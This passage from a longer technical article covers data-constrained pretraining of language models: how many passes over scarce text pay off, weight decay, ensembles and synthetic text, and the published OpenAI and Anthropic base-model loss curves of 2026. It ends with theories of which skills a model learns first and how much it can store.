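Larger models, by contrast, can do better with fewer passes. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) drew 80% of the training text from a pool of 100 million specialised tokens and the rest from general web text. When the pool was mathematical and scientific text, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes over it than with eight. At 520 million parameters, eight passes beat 16 by about 0.5 nats in all twelve paired comparisons, with half the training, and also beat four.

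Copying the best repetition count from a small model can therefore greatly increase a larger model's loss. On court opinions, the count that was best at 80 million parameters gave the 520-million-parameter model a loss 2.5 nats higher than its own best count did, a far larger gap than any between the training recipes discussed so far. Wang and Kanamori instead tracked how the whole loss curve changed across three small sizes and used the trend to pick three candidate counts for the large model. For both medical papers and court opinions, the candidates included the best of the seven counts they tested. They also cite a concurrent study in which the best count rose slightly with model size, but that study kept tokens per parameter fixed, so its larger models also had larger training budgets.

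### Mixing scarce text with plentiful text

The experiments that produced the four-pass rule repeated the entire dataset. Developers more often repeat a small part of a large mixture, as the Olmo 3 figures show. Sedova and colleagues at Apple studied this case in over 2,000 training runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. In one setup, they mixed between 50 million and 1 billion tokens of German with unlimited English and measured the loss on German.

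The best number of passes over the German text reached 15 to 20, depending on the model, the amount of German and the length of training. Sedova and colleagues attribute this to the English text, which keeps supplying new material and so makes it harder for the model to overfit the repeated German. Larger models overfitted sooner but reached a lower loss before doing so. The same general pattern appeared with French, Swahili, mathematics and scientific papers.

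Kotha and Liang found a related effect at the end of training. Developers often finish with a stage of specialised text and sometimes mix in general text to stop the model forgetting what it knew. In experiments with 150-million-parameter models, adding general text also lowered the loss on the specialised text. For instruction-following data, it helped as much as having 1.87 times as much of that data.

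Developers can sometimes control how scarce good text is by changing how strictly they filter for it. Sedova and colleagues sorted web pages by quality and compared a strict filter, which kept 26 million tokens from the top 1%, with looser ones. After 30 billion tokens of training, the best mixture using the strict filter had a loss of 2.80 nats, while one using pages from roughly the top tenth had a loss of 2.33. For runs shorter than about 5 billion tokens, a somewhat stricter filter was better. The quality threshold should therefore fall as training gets longer, because a longer run has to repeat the best pages more times.

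### Getting more from the same text

A developer with plenty of compute but little text can also raise the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and makes it harder for a model to memorise individual passages. Kim and colleagues trace the usual value of 0.1 back to GPT-3, but found that 3.2 worked best for models of 600 million parameters or more trained on 200 million tokens. With the higher value, the loss kept falling as models grew, whereas with ordinary settings a model of 1.4 billion parameters had done worse than one of 600 million.

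They also trained ensembles, groups of models that differ only in their random starting point and the order of the data. An ensemble predicts by averaging its members' log-probabilities. Different members learn different patterns from the same text, so the average can predict better than any single member. Three 300-million-parameter models together outperformed the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

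| Training method, 200 million tokens | Best loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary weight decay, best size and number of passes | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited ensemble of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited-size models | 3.17 |

All but the first figure are extrapolations. The last one implies that ordinary training would need about five times as much text to do as well. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues built, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as ordinary training would with 3.75 times as much text.

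Strong weight decay worsens results when text is plentiful. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 1.0, the repetition penalty fell by about 70%, but the loss on a single pass was higher at every compute budget. With 250 million unique tokens, the stronger setting became worthwhile above roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The same experiments give another reason to be careful with estimates of the entropy floor. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula separately for each weight decay setting, the estimated floor, E, rose from 1.84 nats at 0.1 to 2.05 at 1.0 and 2.79 at 3.0. The text was the same each time, so its true entropy can't have changed, and at least part of E must come from the training method.

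Diffusion language models tolerate repeated data much better. An ordinary model always predicts the next token from the ones before it, so every pass gives it the same prediction tasks. A diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, and each pass hides different ones. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, with enough compute for about 150 passes. It overtook an ordinary model trained under matched conditions. With more unique text, the diffusion model took longer to overtake the ordinary one. Diffusion training therefore uses more compute to make up for limited data, which makes little sense while new text is easy to get.

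Ni and colleagues also found that a model's test scores could keep improving after its loss on unseen text had begun to rise. The effect is even clearer in fine-tuning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B to reason, using worked solutions and a fixed number of training steps. Training on 400 solutions 128 times beat training on 51,200 solutions once by 12 to 26 percentage points on math and science tests, even though loss on unseen solutions rose with repetition. Part of the benefit came from the models learning to finish their answers. Only 24% of answers reached a conclusion after one pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the full explanation open. Their models already had most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about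 how often to repeat a pretraining corpus.

### Rephrased and synthetic text

A developer can have a language model rewrite a document instead of repeating it. Moonshot AI tested this for Kimi K2 by comparing ten passes over the original text with a single pass over ten different rewordings. Accuracy on a test of factual questions was 23.8% with the original text and 28.9% with the rewordings. The model sees each fact the same number of times in both cases, but with the rewordings, memorising one sentence isn't enough.

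A model can learn from text generated by another model of the same size that trained on the same data. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model, the teacher, write new text, then trained a new model of the same size from scratch on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. This student did better than its teacher and roughly matched 3.43 nats, the estimated lowest loss for a single model of any size. With an ensemble of eight models as the teacher, a single student reached 3.36, close to the ensemble's 3.32. Training on generated text can also make models worse, and Kim and colleagues stress that keeping the real text in the mixture was crucial.

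The student's gain can't come from new facts about human writing, because the student had all the data the teacher was trained on. A likely explanation, which Kim and colleagues take from earlier theory, is that the student combines the patterns the teacher learned with those it learns itself, much like a small ensemble. Synthetic text can add new information if the teacher was trained on other data, or if something outside the model checks the output, such as a program that runs generated code.

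Synthetic text also changes the distribution the model learns to predict. For example, a perfect predictor of the partly synthetic K2-Horizon data would reproduce the patterns of model-generated text as well as those of human writing.

### How much public text is left

The usual reference for the total supply is *Will we run out of data?*, a 2024 study by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. They estimated the stock of public human-written text good enough to train on at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure already allows for several passes over the data. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. Yan and colleagues, writing in late 2025, still cite 2028 as a possible date.

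A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by 3% a year. If developers split the extra compute equally between parameters and data, their demand for text doubles every year. It would rise from the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 in 2025 to 288 trillion in 2028.

Published training sets have not followed that path. None of the 2026 models in the earlier tables used more than 33 trillion tokens. Good text may already be hard to find, or these developers may have preferred to spend their compute on other things. The most capable closed models could have used far more, but their developers don't publish the figures.

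Developers have already run out of some kinds of text. Olmo 3's developers trained on their mathematical web pages four and a half times while leaving trillions of tokens of ordinary web text unused. Text is also scarce in languages with few speakers online, where the entire supply may be smaller than what a single run could use. Developers therefore run out of text gradually, one source after another, and respond by repeating the text, rewriting it or loosening their filters.

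### What unlimited passes would lead to

Suppose a developer had unlimited compute but a finite dataset. Training indefinitely would minimise the average loss over that dataset, and by the identity from the first section, the minimum is reached when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. With the fifty As from the earlier example, the model would predict a B with probability 0.26 instead of the true 0.2, which gives an average excess loss of 0.0099 nats after each A in new text.

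The mismatch is much worse with longer contexts. Almost any passage of a few dozen words appears only once in a corpus, so the best fit to the dataset gives a probability of 1 to the token that followed it. On new text, where another author continues the same passage differently, the loss of such a model has no upper limit. A perfect fit to the training data therefore predicts new text very badly, and repeated training moves a large enough model towards that fit unless something prevents it.

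Developers prevent this by stopping early, or with weight decay, ensembles and similar methods. These favour simpler or more stable patterns over memorised ones, which is often the right choice for language. But they can't recover information that the sample doesn't contain. In the linear regression result, for example, the excess error after many passes still depends on the number of examples, n.

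Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens of text and estimated the loss at unlimited compute for each dataset. That loss fell as a power of the number of tokens, with an exponent of 0.23 to 0.24, towards a value between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. They note that if the methods would become perfect predictors given infinite data, this value would be the entropy of the text. With 200 million tokens, even the best recipe levels off at 3.17 nats, which leaves about 1.2 to 1.3 nats of excess loss that more compute would not remove. Halving that excess would take 18 to 20 times as much text.

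Extending the same trend to 300 trillion tokens, the estimated stock of public text, gives an excess loss of about 0.04 to 0.05 nats. This extrapolates the fit across a millionfold increase in data, so the exact figure is very uncertain. But if the trend is even roughly right, a model trained with unlimited compute on all public text would still predict slightly worse on average than a perfect predictor.

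## How far from the floor were the leading models of 2026?

Scaling laws can't show how far the leading closed models were from the floor, because the developers don't publish parameter or token counts. But OpenAI published the losses of its base models on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed loss as a shared measure for limiting the pace of AI development. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with the loss curve for Anthropic's base models.

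### The published losses

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the loss as 0.904 nats per token for GPT-4o, 0.876 for GPT-4.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. As a geometric average, GPT-4o gave the actual next token a probability of about 40%, and the unreleased model gave it about 48%.

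The same article lists these values for Anthropic's models:

| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
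| Fable 5.2 (strongest released model) | 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own data and in their own units. Only the shapes of the two curves are therefore comparable. Anthropic's numbers are about a third of OpenAI's, but that doesn't show that its models are better predictors.

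The unit alone can change a reported loss considerably. If a model's total loss on 320 characters of code is 76 nats, and a tokenizer cuts that code into 100 tokens, the average loss is 0.76 nats per token or 0.24 nats per character. The loss also depends on the text. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), each company used its own code, and a codebase full of repeated patterns has a lower entropy floor than a more varied one.

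For the same reason, neither series can be compared with the floors of 1.7 to 1.9 nats from the Chinchilla fits. Those floors apply to DeepMind's general training text, and code is usually much more predictable. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 is therefore not below any floor that applies to it.

### A lower bound on excess loss

Nobody knows the entropy floor of OpenAI's test code, but it can't be higher than the loss of any later model on the same test. With E as the floor again, an earlier model's excess loss is

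L_earlier − E = (L_earlier − L_later) + (L_later − E)

The last bracket can't be negative. The earlier model's excess loss was therefore at least the difference between the two losses.

GPT-4o's loss was 0.904 nats per token, while the best later model, an unreleased one from OpenAI, reached 0.732 on the same code. GPT-4o was therefore at least 0.172 nats per token above the floor, which is 19% of its total loss. The newer model could compress the code into a file 19% smaller than GPT-4o could.

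Claude 3.7 Sonnet's excess was at least 0.279 − 0.225 = 0.054 on Anthropic's scale, which is also 19% of its total. Dividing by the total removes the unit, but the matching percentages are not evidence that the two models were equally good, because they were tested on different code.

The bound is weaker for newer models because there are fewer later models to compare them with. It is 0.029 nats for GPT-6.2 Astra, or 4% of its loss, and 0.012 nats for Fable 5.2, or 5% of its loss. The bound is zero for each company's newest internal model because no better model is available for comparison, not because the model has reached the floor.

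The bound depends on three conditions:

- **The test must be the same.** OpenAI used a fixed dataset. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI acknowledges it is small, so some of each model's loss depends on which files happened to be in it. All the models faced the same files, however, and much of that luck cancels out when one loss is subtracted from another.
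- **The tokenizer must be the same, or the developer must correct for the change.** Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. Its larger vocabulary should produce fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token even if the predictions are no worse. This could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It would not affect the figure of 0.172 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again afterwards.
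- **The later model must not have trained on the test.** A loss lowered by memorised files no longer limits where the floor can be. Removing the exact files from the training data may not be enough, because codebases often contain several near-copies of the same function.

A change in the training data, by contrast, doesn't invalidate the bound. If OpenAI trained its newer models on more code, they became better predictors of code, and GPT-4o's shortfall on this test was real. But that shortfall would be a poor guide to GPT-4o's excess loss on novels or news articles.

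### How much the unknown floor matters

The next table compares the same two losses under four assumed floors. The third column is the share of GPT-4o's excess loss that the unreleased model has removed. The last column is the increase in compute needed for that reduction under the corrected Chinchilla formula, in which excess loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.178. Better algorithms and data can replace some of that compute, so the last column is best read as effective compute.

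| Assumed floor | Excess loss of the unreleased model | Share of GPT-4o's excess removed | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.032 | 84% | about 30,000 times |
| 0.60 | 0.132 | 57% | about 110 times |
| 0.50 | 0.232 | 43% | about 22 times |
| 0.30 | 0.432 | 28% | about 7 times |

If the floor were just below the newest loss, OpenAI would have needed an enormous gain in effective compute within about two and a half years. Gains of 20 or 100 times are easier to believe, so the unreleased model is probably still some distance from the floor. This inference rests on plausibility rather than measurement. The exponent comes from DeepMind's models on general text, and the right one for OpenAI's models on code could be quite different.

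Estimating the floor properly would require fitting a scaling law to the series, and the losses alone aren't enough for that. OpenAI plotted them against the date, and Raschka would have liked to see them plotted against training compute as well. Without parameter and token counts, it is also impossible to divide a model's excess loss into the part due to its size and the part due to stopping early.

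### The faster fall since early 2026

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take six and a half years at the earlier rate and eleven months at the later one.

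The fit leaves out the unreleased model, so only a few models determine the second slope. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is smaller. Between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, it fell by 0.063 in 37 months, or 0.020 a year. Between Mythos Preview and the internal model of November 2026, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. Because the November model is unreleased, the recent fall may look steeper than it would if only released models were compared. METR also found the acceleration less clear for Anthropic, and suggested this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

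#### Recovered pretraining progress

One explanation for the bend in METR's chart is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and then used its increased computing capacity for one or more larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

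The loss series fits this account quite well. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's loss was little different from GPT-4's almost three years earlier, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception, and its loss was similar to that of the later GPT-5.5. Anthropic's smaller acceleration also fits the account, since its pretraining had not stalled in the same way.

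If catching up is the whole explanation, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research and spare compute. A few months of data can't show whether it will.

#### Algorithmic gains

Better training methods could also have lowered the loss without much more compute. On 4 December, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some used far less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that much recent progress came from better algorithms, not just more compute. Kaplan considers pretraining loss a much better indicator of a model's capability than total training compute.

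DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about a tenth of 10²⁶ operations, estimated from its active parameters and training tokens. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the best use of 10²⁶ operations is a dense model with about 1 trillion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens. Its predicted excess loss on DeepMind's text is 0.063 nats, 40% of Chinchilla's. Better methods would lower that figure by an unknown amount, but 10²⁶ operations alone are not enough to bring a model very close to the floor.

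According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the limit of 10²⁶ operations includes reinforcement learning, so pretraining alone used less. But the limit applies only to "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded it, as may Opus 5.5. He guesses that new pretraining methods from 2026 help about as much as tripling compute.

Nesov also suspects that both companies continue pretraining their models between releases, so a model might be near the compute-optimal point at its first release and overtrained by a later one. He guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. If so, Fable 5's pretraining stopped at a loss of 0.250, when more training could lower the same network's loss to 0.237, so at least 5% of its loss came from stopping early. This would be the most direct evidence of early stopping in a leading model,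 but Anthropic hasn't confirmed his guess.

Algorithmic gains and catching up are mostly compatible explanations. If OpenAI applied two years of research at once, that research consisted largely of better methods, and the only dispute is whether OpenAI can keep finding them at that rate.

#### A measurement artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. One worry is that OpenAI's test consists of code and newer models train on more code, so their loss on this test would fall faster than their loss on text in general.

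Experiments on open models give some evidence against that. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight base models on web text, code and a third mixture of sources, all published after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three were strongly correlated. But the comparison covered only open models, and OpenAI may have changed its training mixture more abruptly.

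The learning rate could also distort the series. Keeping it high to the end of training raised the loss of Yano and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model by 0.127 nats, almost as much as the gap of 0.143 between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra. Kaplan lists the learning-rate schedule, extra training objectives and a test format that was rare in training among the things a developer could change to make a model's loss look worse without harming the finished product. There is no sign that OpenAI measured some models before lowering the learning rate and others after, but the series is consistent only if all the models were measured the same way.

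The artefact explanation seems the weakest of the three as an account of the whole change, because Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, on a different test, and both companies' newer models are clearly more capable. An artefact could still explain part of the sevenfold figure.

### What base-model loss leaves out

To compare base-model loss with capability after post-training, Kaplan used the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI designed the ECI to combine many benchmarks into a single score using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together.

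| Model | Base-model loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same base-model loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering. GPT-4.5 predicted code better than any of the three but scored 12 points below o3. Scores also rose across the Claude Sonnet models, by 10.5 points, with no change in loss.

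Among Anthropic's most recent models, those with lower losses mostly have higher capability scores, up to 186.3 for the internal model of November 2026. One exception is the internal model of August 2026, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4). Kaplan thinks a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its capability but no maximum, because post-training can add a great deal to a base model.

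Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public can use them, so comparing scores within one company is safer than comparing them between the two. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's public ones.

#### Capability at a fixed loss

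Ivanov estimated how much open-weight models improve for reasons other than a lower base-model loss. He used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers, then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date.

At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. So if base models stopped improving, the open-weight frontier would still improve at about 52% of that pace (interval: 35% to 75%).

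That estimate is less extreme than the case of GPT-4o, o1 and o3, where nearly all of the gain came without a lower loss. Both can be right, because OpenAI's three models cover the period when it first applied reinforcement learning to reasoning on a large scale, while all of Ivanov's models were already reasoning models. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models. The estimate also describes a period when developers could improve both pretraining and post-training. If they had to hold the base-model loss fixed, they would probably put more effort into everything else.

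The release date in Ivanov's formula is a proxy for several changes that the formula can't separate. Newer models may have better reinforcement learning, better example answers to learn from, or more computation per question.

#### Why capability scores did not jump in 2026

If a lower loss raises capability, OpenAI's fast progress since February 2026 should have made its capability scores rise faster. According to Techkoll, METR found no such acceleration in the ECI or in its own index, the MCI. In a note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length. Both indices let models use many tokens, so a model that uses them better can score higher even when its base-model loss has barely changed.

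On this hypothesis, OpenAI's progress before 2026 came largely from better use of output tokens, and more of its recent progress has come from pretraining. Together, the two could produce a fairly steady rise in the scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the earlier part of the hypothesis. It describes an acceleration in capability that roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, when the loss of OpenAI's base models was nearly flat. The METR researchers offer the rest only as a possible explanation, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

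## What does a model learn first, and what does it miss, when training stops early?

A published loss is an average over tokens, so an excess such as GPT-6.2 Astra's, at least 0.029 nats per token on OpenAI's code, could come from slightly wrong probabilities on every token or from large errors on a few.

Whether a model has learned a pattern by the time training stops depends on how often the pattern occurs, how much it improves the prediction when it does, and how easily gradient descent (the repeated adjustment of parameters to lower the loss) finds it. The product of the first two is the reduction in average loss. A pattern that applies to one token in 1,000 and lowers the loss on that token by 2 nats reduces the average by 0.002 nats, the same as one that applies to one token in 100 and lowers the loss by 0.2 nats. Each adjustment is based on the average loss over a batch of text, so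 models tend to learn patterns that reduce the average more before those that reduce it less, although ease of learning can change that order.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory of scaling laws from this idea. (The name has nothing to do with rounding parameters.) They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it has either learned or not. A skill might be a single fact or a method such as addition. The model learns the most-used skills first, and the k-th skill applies to a share of tokens

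p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

where α is a positive constant. If every missing skill costs the same extra loss whenever a token needs it, a model that has learned the first n skills has an excess loss proportional to n^(−α).

If each skill also takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). In a single pass over the data, learning skill k takes a number of steps proportional to 1/p_k, so the number of skills learned after S steps grows as S^(1/(α+1)). The excess loss then falls as S^(−α/(α+1)), in many small jumps that add up to a smooth scaling curve.

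In the following example, α is 1, lacking a skill adds 1 nat to the loss on each token that requires it, and the first skill takes 100 steps to learn. The k-th skill then applies to a fraction 0.608/k² of tokens and takes 100k² steps to learn.

| Training stops after | Skills learned | Excess loss (nats) | How often text needs the next skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1 | 0.392 | once in 7 tokens |
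| 10,000 steps | 10 | 0.058 | once in 199 tokens |
| 40,000 steps | 20 | 0.030 | once in 725 tokens |
| 1,000,000 steps | 100 | 0.006 | once in 16,780 tokens |

A developer who stops at 10,000 steps gets 94% of the possible improvement, but the model lacks the eleventh skill and every skill after it. The thousandth skill, which comes up once in 1.6 million tokens, would take 100 million steps. A model can learn a rare skill earlier if the skill reduces the loss enough each time it is used. For example, if learning speed were proportional to a skill's total contribution, and the fiftieth skill saved 8 nats per use instead of 1, it would take about 31,000 steps instead of 250,000.

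Language probably has a much longer tail of rare skills than this example does. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 in the Pythia models. At that value, the ten most-used skills would remove only about 21% of the excess loss, and a model with a million skills would still have about 30% of it left. But they fitted a power law to the whole loss, without a separate entropy floor. The corrected Chinchilla fit includes a floor, and with its exponent of 0.35, a million skills would leave less than 1%. The results depend so much on the exponent that this model of skills doesn't give a reliable count of what a real language model lacks.

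### Evidence for separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested their theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to tell whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped sharply, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks.

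Their evidence from language models is weaker. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens need several skills, but concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how training on each one would change the model's parameters. Many groups looked like skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall off with a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

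In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed individual tokens on a larger scale, with more than 110 training runs and models of up to 6 billion parameters. In their main run, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. The loss on a typical token in the test text stayed high at first, then fell within a fairly short stretch of training and levelled off. For a given token, the loss fell at about the same time in runs with different random seeds, so the timing depends mainly on the text.

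These learning times roughly followed a power law. Their distribution and a single average shape for the drop were enough to reproduce the slope of the whole loss curve. The method also worked when Wang and colleagues varied the amount of data or the model's size. When they gave more weight to text with many tokens that the model was about to learn, the loss fell 11% faster.

This is good evidence that models learn different tokens at different times, but weaker evidence that each token depends on a single skill. Wang and colleagues fitted a single S-shaped drop to each token's loss, which could hide several smaller improvements.

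### The order of learning

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then mathematics and factual knowledge, and finally explicit reasoning and code. It learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a few preceding words before those that needed hundreds. It had still not learned some tokens when training ended.

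Frequency alone doesn't explain this order. Wang and colleagues also trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common, and it learned the shortest first and the longest last. The average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following the usual power law, presumably because the training data had no long tail of rare, difficult cases.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares language models with n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. As training continues, the language models' predictions agree more closely with those of n-gram models that use more preceding words. But the language models still give too much probability to common words, even when the preceding words make them unlikely. Their errors are therefore biased towards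 the simpler statistics they learned first.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar order in small transformers, which learn pairs of adjacent tokens first, then longer sequences, and later more complex patterns such as nested brackets. Some skills also depend on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work on language-model checkpoints in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A rarely used component could therefore delay a more common skill that depends on it. The quantization model leaves out this effect because it treats skills as independent.

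### Other explanations of scaling laws

Rival theories also produce power laws, but imply that unconverged models lack different things.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a Domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another and each takes about the same time. In this model, excess loss shrinks at the same rate with training steps as with model size. In the quantization model, it shrinks more slowly with steps because rare skills take longer to learn. Given the corrected Chinchilla size exponent of 0.348, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.348/1.348, or 0.26, while the Domino model predicts 0.348. The fitted value is 0.366, which is closer to the Domino model's prediction. The original Chinchilla fit agreed better with the quantization model, which predicted 0.25 when the fitted value was 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* doesn't claim that the Domino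 model fully describes scaling.

Another explanation is that the features a network has learned interfere with one another. A network can store more features than its internal representation has dimensions, but then the features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an argument that the loss from this interference should fall in proportion to 1/width. The exponent fitted to open language models was 0.91, close to the predicted 1, but this doesn't show that interference causes the loss. If it does, a small model may have learned most features but represent all of them imprecisely, so its excess loss would be spread more evenly.

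As the first section explained, a model with too little data can't use distant context. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the data exponent from this limit. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the results of training runs on simple stories and Wikipedia articles.

These explanations could all be true. A large model could lack rare facts, use distant text poorly and represent common features imprecisely at the same time.

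### Fresh data and repeated data

A pattern can be missing because the model needs more training steps or because it needs more examples. Nakkiran and colleagues separated these causes in the image-classifier experiments described in the first section. They split the test error of a network trained on repeated images into two parts:

test error with repeated data = test error with fresh data after the same number of steps + the difference due to repetition

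The second part usually stayed small until the network classified 99% of its training images correctly. The result also held for photographs of dogs and birds, where one copy of each network made 120 passes over 10,000 images and the other made fewer than eight passes over 155,000. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, had lower test errors than general-purpose networks. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how quickly convolutional networks learn from fresh data.

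If language models behave similarly, the average loss at the end of a mostly single-pass run depends mainly on how fast the model learns. This may also be why a second pass works almost as well as new text on average, because the model needs more steps rather than more examples to learn many common patterns.

The two networks could still differ on rare patterns. Suppose a pattern occurs in one image in 100,000. Five million fresh images would contain about 50 examples, while a set of 50,000 has a 61% chance of containing none, in which case repeating the set 100 times would not help. Yet the pattern affects only 0.001% of test images, so the two networks could have almost the same average error. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) makes this point with the quantization model, in which learning a skill takes a minimum number of examples in the unique text and repeated passes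 create no new rare skills.

### How much a model can store

Facts are a useful test of what a model lacks because most can't be worked out from other facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. These details contain about 47 bits of information per person, so the researchers could calculate how much each model had stored.

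In one study, language models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, while a GPT-2-type model stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100. An exposure is one statement of the fact, in any wording, so a single pass over a web corpus can provide a thousand exposures to a famous fact and none to an obscure one. By the study's estimate, a well-trained 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, more than the content of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

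Junk text can greatly reduce this capacity. When seven-eighths of the training tokens came from junk biographies, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 exposures, but only 1.3 times less after 1,000. Marking the useful text with a special token cut the 20-fold loss to about twofold, so the models had room for the facts but had not been learning them efficiently.

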